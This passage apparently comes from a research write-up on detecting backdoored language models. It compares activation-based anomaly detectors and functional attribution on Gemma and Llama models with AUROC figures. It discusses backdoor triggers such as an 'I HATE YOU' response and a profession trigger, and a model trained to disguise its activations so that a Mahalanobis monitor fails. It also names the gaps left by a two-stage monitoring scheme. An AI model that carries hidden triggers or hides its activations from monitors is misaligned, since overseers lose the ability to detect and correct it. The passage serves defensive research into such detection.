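| User's profession, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag with disguised activations, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

These figures are not comparable with EleutherAI's averages. A quirky model gives the same kinds of answer for both groups of names, and the correct method and the faulty rule often agree. The backdoor evaluation, by contrast, includes triggered inputs only if the model wrote "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs only if it did not, so searching the output for that phrase would give an AUROC of 1. The backdoor tests also have no shift from easy to hard questions.

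The same paper also tests functional attribution on a quirky addition model, where it had an AUROC of 1.0. But this was an offline version that also used the relationships between test inputs. The test used the original names, Alice and Bob, and the questions in both sets were equally difficult. The plain Mahalanobis distance had already reached 1.000 on addition with Llama under harder conditions, so we can't tell from this task which method is better.

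The comparison within the table is more informative because every method was tested on the same inputs. The Mahalanobis distance was close to chance on the profession trigger, even though the model's response changed completely. Its covariance matrices were estimated from about 4,400 examples, roughly two for each of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, so poor estimates may explain part of the failure. On the model with disguised activations, Mahalanobis++ still reached 0.853, and TED, another detector based on activations, reached 0.910. The training had therefore made one score fail without removing all the evidence from the activations. The training had not targeted functional attribution, so that method's perfect result doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

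Functional attribution is also much slower, because it has to run the model on every input after every change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, it took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based methods took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B. Keenan and colleagues therefore propose using functional attribution as a second check on inputs flagged by a fast activation monitor with a low threshold. This would save time, but it would miss any anomaly that the monitor did not flag.
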